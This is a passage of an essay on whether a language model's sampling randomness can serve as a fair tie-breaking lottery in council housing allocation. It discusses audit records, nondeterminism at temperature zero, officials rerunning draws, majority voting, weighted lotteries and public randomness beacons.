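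The conversion rounds the probabilities, so some fairness may be lost. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia prove limits on that loss, and their experiments on real pools of volunteers suggest that it is small. The volunteers must also be sure that the organisers fixed the list before drawing the balls, and most will have to rely on experts to confirm that no fairer list exists. But a volunteer can work out her own odds from the list. Ana and Ben can't do this with a language model, because nobody has written down the probability that it will name either of them.

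### What an auditor would need from the council

Suppose the council still wants to use the model as its lottery. An auditor would need at least these records:

| Record | What the auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Whether the council had tested the odds of the model that made the draw |
| Complete input, including standing instructions and the order of the files | Whether anyone changed something that could tilt the odds |
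| Temperature and other settings | Whether they matched those in the test |
| Seed, if there is one, and where it came from | Whether anyone could have known or chosen the result |
| Every reply in full, with the time of each | How many runs there were and which came first |
| The rule for failed runs | Whether the official had grounds to run the model again |
| The council's final decision | Whether the result stood |

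The auditor should receive the input, the settings and the rule before the draw. Several days before the 1917 draft lottery, American officials published the serial numbers of the men they might draft, because people might otherwise have suspected them of assigning the numbers after seeing which ones were drawn. An official who can still reorder the files or reword the instructions after a trial run has a similar opportunity to manipulate the result.

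Even the model version can be awkward to record. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested models through a cloud platform that identified them by general names, not by dated versions. The platform did report the version behind each name, and none changed during the main experiment. However, an older version of Gemini that Ayyagari had planned to include disappeared from the platform during the study. If Ben appeals after a year, the auditor may find that the model no longer exists.

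Failed runs can create extra draws that nobody notices. In one of Ayyagari's early trials, the software could not find a usable verdict in about 24% of the replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A working system would probably retry automatically after such a reply. Suppose the council's model is equally likely to name Ana or Ben, but the software fails to read 24% of the replies that name Ana and none of those that name Ben. Each run then has a 38% chance of producing a readable reply for Ana and a 50% chance of producing one for Ben. If the software retries until it can read a reply, Ana's chance falls to 38 / (38 + 50), or 43%. A log that keeps only the last reply will show one clean run. Ayyagari largely avoided the problem by forcing the models to answer in a fixed format, and a council could do the same.

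If the official can edit the log, the auditor has to trust the person under examination. The model's provider may have its own record of how many requests came from the council's account, which would be a useful check, but it would not reveal runs from the official's personal account. Even when each run is a fresh random draw, so that she cannot use a private run to predict who will win the real one, she can use fifty private runs to learn which order of the files suits her favourite.

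### Running the saved input again

An auditor with a complete log who sends the same input to the same model will fail to reproduce the result more often than one would expect, even with the temperature at zero. Ayyagari had four models compare pairs of answers to questions from standard tests, ten times on identical input. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts changed at a rate of 4.9% on the Arena-Hard questions, which Yorke also used, and 5.3% on AlpacaEval 2. In comparisons where the model's verdict varied at all, the rate was about 40%, which implies that only roughly one comparison in eight was unstable.

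Some models changed their verdicts far more often than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10% across the tests. Ayyagari used a single platform and did not try to isolate the causes, and newer models have since appeared, so a council would need to measure the rate for its own system. It could not assume that fixing the model version and setting the temperature to zero would stop verdicts from changing.

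So if the official logged Ana and the auditor's run produces Ben, that doesn't show that anyone tampered with anything. A match doesn't rule out tampering either. Suppose the official got Ben first, deleted that reply, ran the model again and logged the second reply, which was Ana. If the odds are even, the auditor will get Ana half the time, the same as if Ana had been the official's first and only result.

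Rerunning the model many times could expose a false log only if the model nearly always picks the same person. If it names Ben in all of 200 new runs, a log that records Ana as the result of a single run looks suspicious. But Ana then had hardly any chance of winning honestly, so the model was never a fair lottery. The closer the odds are to even, the less reruns can help check the original result.

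In principle, an auditor could reproduce the model's reply token by token if the council ran its own copy of an open model, recorded the seed, and used software that does the arithmetic identically on every run. But an official could still try several seeds as easily as she can send a file several times, unless the seed came from a public source she did not control.

If replay fails, the auditor might ask other models whether the logged verdict was reasonable. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. The researchers did not assume that a temperature of zero guarantees repeatable marks, and they checked this separately for three of their models. In the main comparison, three qualified examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 answers to questions in the style of the Thai bar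 examination, using the same reference answers and marking rules. On ten of the answers, all the marks were close together.

The examiners disagreed on the other five. The marking rules did not cover an answer that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive statute. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 marks out of ten, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 gave marks in or near the range of the two more generous examiners, and none consistently matched the third. The sample is small, and all of the disagreement comes from one question. Still, if the logged verdict had followed the third examiner's reading, a panel of models would probably have marked it as a mistake, even though a qualified person had reached the same view. Even if all 26 models had agreed with a verdict, we could not tell from their agreement how many times an official ran the model to get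 it.

### Three tries

An official who can run the model repeatedly and keep the reply she prefers does not need to tamper with the odds. If the odds are even and she allows herself three tries, the probability that Ana's name comes up at least once is:

1 − (½ × ½ × ½) = 87.5%

More generally, if each run names Ana with probability p, the probability of getting her name at least once in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k:

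| Chance of Ana on each run | One try | Three tries | Five tries | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |

Running the model more than once can still be fair. If the council had decided in advance to ignore the first reply and use the second, Ana and Ben would have had the same odds as on a single run. A majority vote over three runs would also be fair if each run had even odds. The lottery stops being fair when someone chooses among the replies after seeing them. The official in the original example had one reply for Ana, one for Ben, and no rule about which counted, so the decision was hers no matter how even the model's odds had been.

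A complete log would reveal only some of this. An official who wants Ana to win and is prepared to run the model up to three times will get Ana's name on the first run in half of cases. The official will then stop, and the log will accurately show one run. Even in those cases, Ben did not have a 50% chance, because the official would have run the model again if his name had come up.

As Henning argues, even odds give someone a real chance only if the result binds. Henning answers the objection that this lets a later decision change the past by arguing that whether someone had a chance always depends partly on what happens after the draw. Examining the draw alone is therefore never enough. The auditor also has to follow the case until Ana has the keys, and judge whether Ben would have got them if the reply had named him.

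A binding rule that the council adopted in advance is good evidence that he would have. The official's other cases can also provide evidence. Suppose she has handled ten balanced cases, each with one applicant she had some reason to favour. In a fair lottery, her favourites would win nine or more of the ten about 1% of the time. If she reran the draw whenever her favourite lost, up to three tries per case, that would rise to 64%. Complete logs would then show repeated runs in about half of the cases, whereas an honest official's logs would show none without a recorded reason.

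These checks work best if the auditor knows whom the official might want to help. An official who has no regular favourites, but reruns the model whenever she finds the first explanation unconvincing, will leave no pattern among the winners. Only a complete count of the runs can reveal what she did. She may not realise she did anything wrong, since asking again is a natural response to a doubtful answer from a chatbot.

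### When a second draw is justified

A rule against all second draws would be too strict, because some are legitimate. The State Department had good grounds to hold one, because the first had given some entrants a great advantage over others. It also drew from the original entries, so nobody could improve their position by entering again. Le Blevennec thinks that winning a fair draw gives the winner a claim to the prize. On that view, the first group of visa winners had no such claim, because their draw was unfair.

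Changes in circumstances are harder. Vong's problem of the sailors arises when more people need the good after a fair draw has already produced a winner. In the council's version, suppose that Ana has won a fair draw against Ben, and that Cara, whose claim is just as strong, applies before the keys change hands. The council could respond in several ways:

| Second draw | Ana's chance in it | Overall chances of Ana, Ben and Cara |
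|---|---|---|
| Ana against Cara, with equal odds | 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| Ana, Ben and Cara, with equal odds, cancelling the first draw | 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Ana against Cara, with odds of two to one for Ana | 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Overall chances are measured from before the first draw. The first option gives Cara twice the overall chance of either of the others, though it looks fair to anyone who sees only the second draw. The second follows Vong's approach, and the third follows the one that Broome suggested and Le Blevennec defends. Both give everyone an overall chance of one third, but Ana, who won the first draw, is twice as likely to keep the flat under the third as under the second. An official who can choose between these two after the first draw can therefore help or harm Ana, and can cite a respected philosopher in support of either choice.

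The auditor needs to see that the council chose its rule before it knew who had won. The third option also requires odds of exactly two to one. A die can provide them, with four faces for Ana and two for Cara, but an operator can't set a language model to name one applicant exactly twice as often as another.

A closing date would prevent most of these cases. If the council considers only people who applied by a certain day, Cara enters the next draw and Ana's win stands. A winner might still withdraw, and with several applicants that could lead to a new draw for the same flat. The draft lottery avoided this by drawing a full order of birthdays at the start. A council could do the same with its tied applicants, so that if the first person turned the flat down, it would go to the second without another draw.

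For the remaining cases, such as a computer fault or a missing document, the council needs a list of grounds for cancelling a result. Someone should be able to confirm each ground without knowing who won. "The software returned no name" meets this test, and so does "one applicant's hospital report was missing from the input". "The explanation was unconvincing" does not, because the official sees the name with the explanation and may find the explanation unconvincing only because of the name.

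## How to replace sampling noise with a real lottery or a rule

Once a panel has found Ana's and Ben's claims balanced, the council no longer needs the model's judgement, so it need not go to the trouble of auditing the model's draw. It could report the balance and leave the choice to people, apply a fixed tie-breaking rule, take the majority of many runs, or hold a separate lottery. Suppose the model names Ana in 55% of runs on these files. Her chance of getting the place then depends on the method:

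| Method | Ana's chance |
|---|---|
| One run of the model | 55% |
| An official chooses | Unknown |
| The earlier application wins | 100% if hers was earlier, otherwise 0% |
| Majority of 101 runs | 84% |
| A separate lottery with equal odds | 50% |

### Returning the case to people

A system could tell the official that the reviewers found neither claim stronger, and leave the decision to her. Unlike a draw, she can phone the hospital about a missing report or ask a manager what the council means by "unsuitable" housing. She can also answer for the decision afterwards. This is the best option when anyone doubts that the case is balanced.

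If nobody doubts it, returning the case only postpones the problem. The official has no more reasons than the panel had, so she will have to pick. Henning would allow that, but the council would still have to watch for patterns in her picks. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) conclude that the natural inconsistency of human decisions could not serve as a lottery, because nothing makes it follow the strength of the claims, and social biases often concentrate the bad outcomes on marginalised groups. The same objection applies to sampling noise.

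### A fixed tie-breaking rule

A rule such as "the earlier application wins" takes almost no effort to apply. Ana and Ben can read it before they apply, and no official can improve a friend's chances by rerunning the decision. Many authorities included tie-breakers in their plans for rationing care during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Against tiebreaking arguments in priority setting* (Jølstad and Gustavsson, 2023) cites a survey of 26 US state guidelines that found tie-breakers in about half of them.

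Jølstad and Gustavsson accept lotteries as tie-breakers, because a lottery preserves impartiality. They object to deciding ties by some factor that the main criteria leave out. One proposal they discuss would allocate livers by medical need and waiting time, and consider patients' responsibility for their own illness only to break ties.

They ask why a factor that matters in a tie should not matter otherwise. Suppose the council ranks applicants by points for need and uses waiting time only to break ties. One extra day of waiting would then decide a tie, but ten extra years could not make up for a single point. If waiting matters, the council should include it in the points, with a small weight if it matters only a little.

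Supporters of such tie-breakers often say they are unsure how much a factor matters and want to give it minimal influence. Jølstad and Gustavsson reply that the factor has the greatest possible influence whenever there is a tie, and that some schemes produce many ties. For example, Australian pandemic guidelines sorted patients into high and low priority, so everyone in the high group was tied, and being a health worker could decide who got treatment.

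Jølstad and Gustavsson also doubt that such a minor tie-breaker could outweigh the reasons for a lottery, which seem strongest when the main criteria are tied. This objection assumes that there is some reason to hold a lottery. Henning disputes that, but Jølstad and Gustavsson find it hard to believe that there is none. They add that tie-breakers can also tie, so anyone who rejects lotteries will need a third factor and then a fourth. Henning could answer that the official may then pick without a lottery.

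Alphabetical order avoids the complaint about hidden values, because nobody thinks it matters morally. But it would favour Ana over Ben every time they tied, and Zoe would lose nearly every tie. The rule is fine for choosing between two opening lines of a poem, but a council that uses it to allocate homes will keep disappointing the same people.

### A majority of many runs

Voting over several runs works well when a question has a right answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes self-consistency, in which a model works through a problem several times and gives the most common answer. This method has produced large gains on school mathematics problems. If correct runs agree and mistaken runs reach different answers, the correct answer will usually win the vote.

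A balanced case has no correct winner for the runs to agree on, so the vote only finds out which way the model leans. If Ana's chance is 55% on each of 101 independent runs, she needs at least 51 of them:

P(Ana wins) = the sum, for k from 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101 − k) ≈ 84%

Here k is the number of runs that name Ana, and C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs those are. Ben's chance has fallen from 45% to 16%, although nothing about his claim has changed. More runs make the result more lopsided:

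| Ana's chance on each run | 11 runs | 101 runs | 1,001 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |

A majority vote therefore removes most of the randomness but keeps whatever caused the lean. If the model leans 55% towards the more fluent letter, single runs on 1,000 balanced pairs would give about 550 homes to the applicants with the more fluent letters, and majority votes over 101 runs would give them about 840. Listing each applicant first in half the runs would cancel a preference for the first file, but not one for fluent letters.

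The public may still accept voting more readily. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) reports a survey on what to do when equally good models give different predictions. Participants were comfortable with using a more complex model, such as one that combines several others, but strongly disliked choosing at random. The researchers suggest that machine learning may lead people to expect that a best allocation exists and that a better program could find it. If so, a council that holds a lottery should explain that its reviewers looked for a better claim and found none.

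### One repeatable answer

Another idea is to keep a single run but make the software give the same answer every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* treats variation at temperature zero as a fault that engineers can fix. The lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 replies matched.

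This makes errors easier to trace and experiments easier to repeat, but it is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the lab's improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

Joshi and colleagues take the opposite view and argue that forcing one output per prompt hides how a model behaves. If a model gives a harmful reply once in a thousand runs, a test that checks only one fixed reply will probably miss it. They distinguish three kinds of stability: identical output on every run, a stable spread of outputs, and a stable meaning even when the wording varies. They think developers should aim for the last two. A lottery needs the stable spread, because the odds must stay as the council announced them.

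The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because software can do its arithmetic in a fixed order and still sample with a new seed for each run. If it records the seeds, an auditor can repeat any run, and a tester can still see the full spread of verdicts.

Suppose two housing applicants, Ana and Ben, score so closely that rounding decides who comes first. An engineer can fix the order of the additions so that the same name always comes out, but a different fixed order might have produced the other name just as reliably. Ana would then win every time because of a choice that had nothing to do with housing, which gives Ben no better reason for losing.

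The result may not even last. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics processors that run a model can significantly change its answers, especially if it is a reasoning model. If a provider replaced its processors, a system that always picked Ana could start always picking Ben.

### The argument for randomising allocations

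Jain and colleagues argue that many scarce goods should go by deliberate lottery when machine learning helps to allocate them. Their first reason is Broome's theory of claims. If two people need one kidney, and one has a 51% chance of surviving with it and the other 49%, giving it automatically to the first leaves the second with no chance at all, even though the claims are almost equal. They want stronger claims to get better chances, and every claim to get some chance. One method that meets both conditions draws one winner at a time:

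chance of winning this round = strength of the person's claim / total strength of all the remaining claims

Their second reason is that a program can only estimate how strong a claim is. In one well-known US census dataset, 95% of people had the same recorded characteristics as at least one high earner and at least one low earner, so no program could reliably tell from those characteristics which of them were high earners. Always choosing the highest score treats an uncertain estimate as exact.

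The third reason is repeated exclusion, which Creel and Hellman raised. They note that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of hiring software. Exclusion can also build up over time. For example, someone who missed out on good medical treatment may look like a worse candidate for the next treatment than someone who got it.

Jain and colleagues accept that it would be very unfair if a patient with a 1% chance of survival won a weighted draw against one with a 99% chance. They therefore propose a partial lottery, in which people with the strongest claims get places outright, those with the weakest get none, and only those near the cut-off enter the draw.

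The researchers tested this on Swiss records from 2003, using 78,294 unemployed people who had received no help from the programmes under study. The aim was to give a quarter of them places, choosing people who would stay out of work for at least a year. On average, 63.3% of the people with the highest predicted risk stayed out of work that long. The researchers then gave half the places to the people with the highest scores and drew lots for the rest among the next 25%. This lowered the success rate by only 0.8%.

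In another version, they trained 11 copies of a model on different random halves of the training data. Anyone whom all 11 copies put in the top quarter got a place. Everyone else's chance was proportional to the number of copies that chose them. With one type of model, this put 32% of the places into the lottery and lowered the success rate from 64.3% to 64.1%. With a less stable type, it put 74% of the places into the lottery, and the rate fell from 62.9% to 61.5%.

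Of these proposals, this version is the closest to the defence of sampling noise. A single run of a language model also gives Ana a chance equal to the share of runs that name her, so a defender could call it the same sort of lottery. But each of the 11 copies predicted whether a person would still be unemployed a year later, which researchers could check, so the share of copies carried some information about the person's claim. Nobody has shown that the share of runs naming Ana carries information about hers. If the panel is right that her claim and Ben's are balanced, the two should have equal chances, and a 55% share is an error in the odds.

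Jain and colleagues also simulated several organisations choosing from the same applicants. In one set-up, where most claims were of middling strength, a partial lottery lowered the expected success rate by 2%. With more than two organisations, it also cut by over 20% the share of people whom every organisation rejected. The researchers invented the applicants and decided how strong their claims were, so the size of the benefit in a real job market could be quite different.

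In a follow-up using hospital data, *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025), researchers built hundreds of models that were about equally good at finding patients with chronic illnesses, and used each one to fill a limited number of places in a care programme. Depending on how the models were made, 10–30% of the qualified patients got no place under any of them. This weakens Creel and Hellman's suggestion of switching between good models at random, since some people would miss out whichever model was used. Averaging the models' predictions did not solve the problem either, and skewed the selection towards older patients. Drawing lots near the cut-off spread the places more widely and reduced accuracy by only about 1%.

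The main philosophical reply concerns unequal claims. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that some job applicants are better qualified than others, and that Broome finds it plausible to give the weaker ones a chance but offers no further argument for it. Perhaps, as on Lazenby's view, the job should go to whoever has the strongest claim. Fumagalli (2022), in *We should not use randomization procedures to allocate scarce life-saving resources*, had already argued that the usual arguments for lotteries cover fewer life-saving cases than their supporters think. The point about unequal claims is a serious challenge to drawing lots between applicants whom the council can rank, but it doesn't apply to Ana and Ben, because neither has the stronger claim.

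### Equal or weighted odds when one side is slightly ahead

Suppose instead that the reviewers think Ana is very slightly ahead. The council could house her outright, hold a lottery weighted in her favour, or ignore the difference and give both applicants equal odds. The kidney example shows what is at stake, if the weights are the two patients' chances of survival:

| The two patients' chances of survival | Recipient survives if the stronger claim wins | With a weighted lottery | With an equal lottery |
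|---|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 51% | 50.02% | 50% |
| 99% and 1% | 99% | 98.02% | 50% |

When the claims are nearly equal, weighted and equal lotteries are almost the same, so the main choice is whether to hold a lottery at all. Holding one lowers survival by about one percentage point. When the claims are far apart, an equal lottery is plainly a bad idea. A weighted lottery is much better, but it still gives the kidney to the wrong patient one time in a hundred.

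Weighted lotteries also need a scale with a meaningful zero. If Ana has 70 points and Ben has 69, weighting by points gives Ana a 50.4% chance (70/139). But if every eligible applicant starts with 60 points, the council might weigh only the points above 60, which gives her 52.6% (10/19). If everyone starts with 68, her chance is two in three, although the applicants and the gap between them are the same. Jain and colleagues reply to a similar objection that the strength of claims is hard to measure on any theory. That is true, but a council that only ranks its applicants does not need to know where zero is.

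Some cases have a natural zero, though housing points rarely do. Saunders (2009), in *A Defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, defends weighted odds for a rescuer who can save either a larger or a smaller group. If the groups contain five people and one person, the weights can be five and one.

Equal odds are easier to defend when the council can't trust such small differences. It can treat everyone with, say, 65 to 70 points as tied and draw lots within that band. It should publish the bands before anyone applies, because under an ordinary points scheme Ana's one extra point entitles her to the home. Bands also create new cutoffs, so someone with 64 points would have no chance against someone with 65.

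Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, give another argument for bands. They consider two groups whose average scores differ, and ask how many times likelier a member of the higher-scoring group is to get a scarce place. When very few people can get one, this ratio grows roughly in proportion to:

exp(t × ρ × Δ)

Here t is the cut-off score, which rises as places get scarcer; ρ is how precisely the program ranks people, from 0 to 1; and Δ is the gap between the groups' averages. In one of their simulations, there were places for 5% of people and the gap was half a standard deviation. With perfect precision (ρ = 1), 7.4% of one group and 2.6% of the other got places. If ρ were 0.2, the shares under the same model would be about 5.5% and 4.5%.

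Noise thus protects the lower-scoring group, but this is a weaker defence of sampling noise if the scores reflect real need. In Moon and colleagues' example from US cancer records, Black patients had a higher predicted risk of death than white patients. A more precise ranking would therefore give them more of a scarce treatment, and noise would reduce their share. Moon and colleagues call the trade-off a matter for policy. Their noise was also independent of which group a person belonged to, which is not guaranteed with a language model that reacts to names or writing style.

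### A lottery for Ana and Ben

Return to the case in which neither applicant is ahead. The council could run the lottery as follows:

1. Five reviewers sign a finding that neither claim is stronger. The council tells both applicants and deals with any objections.
2. It numbers the applicants, making Ana applicant 1 and Ben applicant 2, and tells each of them and an outside auditor which number is whose.
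3. It publishes the rule for the draw, including the odds.
4. At the stated time, everyone reads the same random number from a public source.
5. The council gives the home to the winner and keeps the finding, the rule, the random number and the signed tenancy together.

The published rule could be very short:

> At noon on Friday 20 November 2026, we will read the number that the NIST randomness beacon publishes for that minute. If it is even, applicant 1 will get the place, and if it is odd, applicant 2 will. Each applicant has a 50% chance. If the beacon publishes no number for noon, we will use the next number it publishes.

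The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the beacon, which publishes a long random number every minute, with the time and a digital signature that shows where the number came from. If the number for noon ends in 7, it is odd, so Ben gets the home. Anyone can look up the number and confirm that the council read it correctly. Models can reliably turn a supplied random number into a choice, but the council has no reason to use one here.

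It is important that the council fixes the rule before the number exists and cannot change it later, so that nobody can choose a rule to suit the number. Cryptographers call this committing in advance. If the official could see the number first, she could then decide that odd meant Ana.

The numbering of the applicants needs the same protection, because an official who kept the list in a drawer could swap the names after noon. Giving the list to the auditor beforehand prevents this. If the council wants public proof without publishing anyone's name, it can post a hash of the list, which is a short code that a program computes from the text. Changing even one letter gives a completely different code, so anyone who later sees the list can run the same program and check that the codes match. The council has to add a long random string to the list first, because there are only two possible lists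 and a curious neighbour could otherwise compute the code for each and see which one matched.

A fingerprint doesn't prove there was only one list. A dishonest official could post two fingerprints, one for each numbering, and later reveal only the list that suited her. The rule for the draw therefore has to identify the single fingerprint that counts.

Using the NIST beacon means trusting the institute not to choose the number or leak it early. An alternative called drand spreads that trust over a group of independent organisations, which produce each number jointly. No single member can predict or alter the numbers. However, the members' secret keys determine all future numbers, so enough members acting together could work out next Friday's number today. Someone who thinks Ben is owed an objective chance might prefer NIST's beacon, which draws on physical noise.

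The council can also combine a NIST number with a drand number. Ana wins if both numbers are even or both are odd, and Ben wins otherwise. As with Tukey's two coins, Ana and Ben then have equal chances if at least one source is fair and independent of the other. The council should choose a drand number due shortly after the NIST one, so that nobody at NIST can see the drand number before publishing their own.

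With three applicants, the council can divide the number by three and use the remainder (0, 1 or 2) to pick one. It should divide the full number, not just the last decimal digit. Four of the ten digits (0, 3, 6 and 9) leave a remainder of 0, so using only the last digit would give the applicant assigned 0 a 40% chance.

For a single flat, a coin toss in front of both applicants and a witness would work just as well. A public source is more useful when a council has hundreds of ties, when applicants can't attend, or when an auditor may need to check the draw a year later. It also avoids the mixing problems that spoiled the draft lottery.

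### How this lottery can still go wrong

A fair draw cannot correct a false finding of balance. Suppose the panel declares 100 cases balanced, but in 20 of them one applicant had the stronger claim. A fair lottery will give the home to the wrong person in about ten of those 20, and the records of the draws will not reveal the errors.

An official could exploit this deliberately to help a friend whose claim to a home is clearly weaker. If she persuades the panel to call the case a tie, his chance rises from zero to 50%, without her tampering with the draw. It would help if the reviewers read the files separately, with names removed, and if the auditor sent some of the declared ties to a second panel. The auditor should also look into any official whose cases end in ties unusually often.

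Reviewers may also declare ties because it is easier than deciding. Jain, Creel and Wilson exclude criminal trials from their proposal for a similar reason. Defendants do not compete with one another for acquittals, and each is owed a judgement about their own conduct. Drawing lots would be wrong there even if the evidence looked evenly balanced, since courts are already required to acquit when the prosecution has not proved its case.

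The council may also owe a judgement, though of a different sort. If 40 of its ties in one year are between someone with no settled home and someone whose flat is making them ill, the councillors should first try to decide in public which need has priority. If they conclude that neither does, the council can keep drawing lots. If they decide health comes first, Ben should get the home without a draw.
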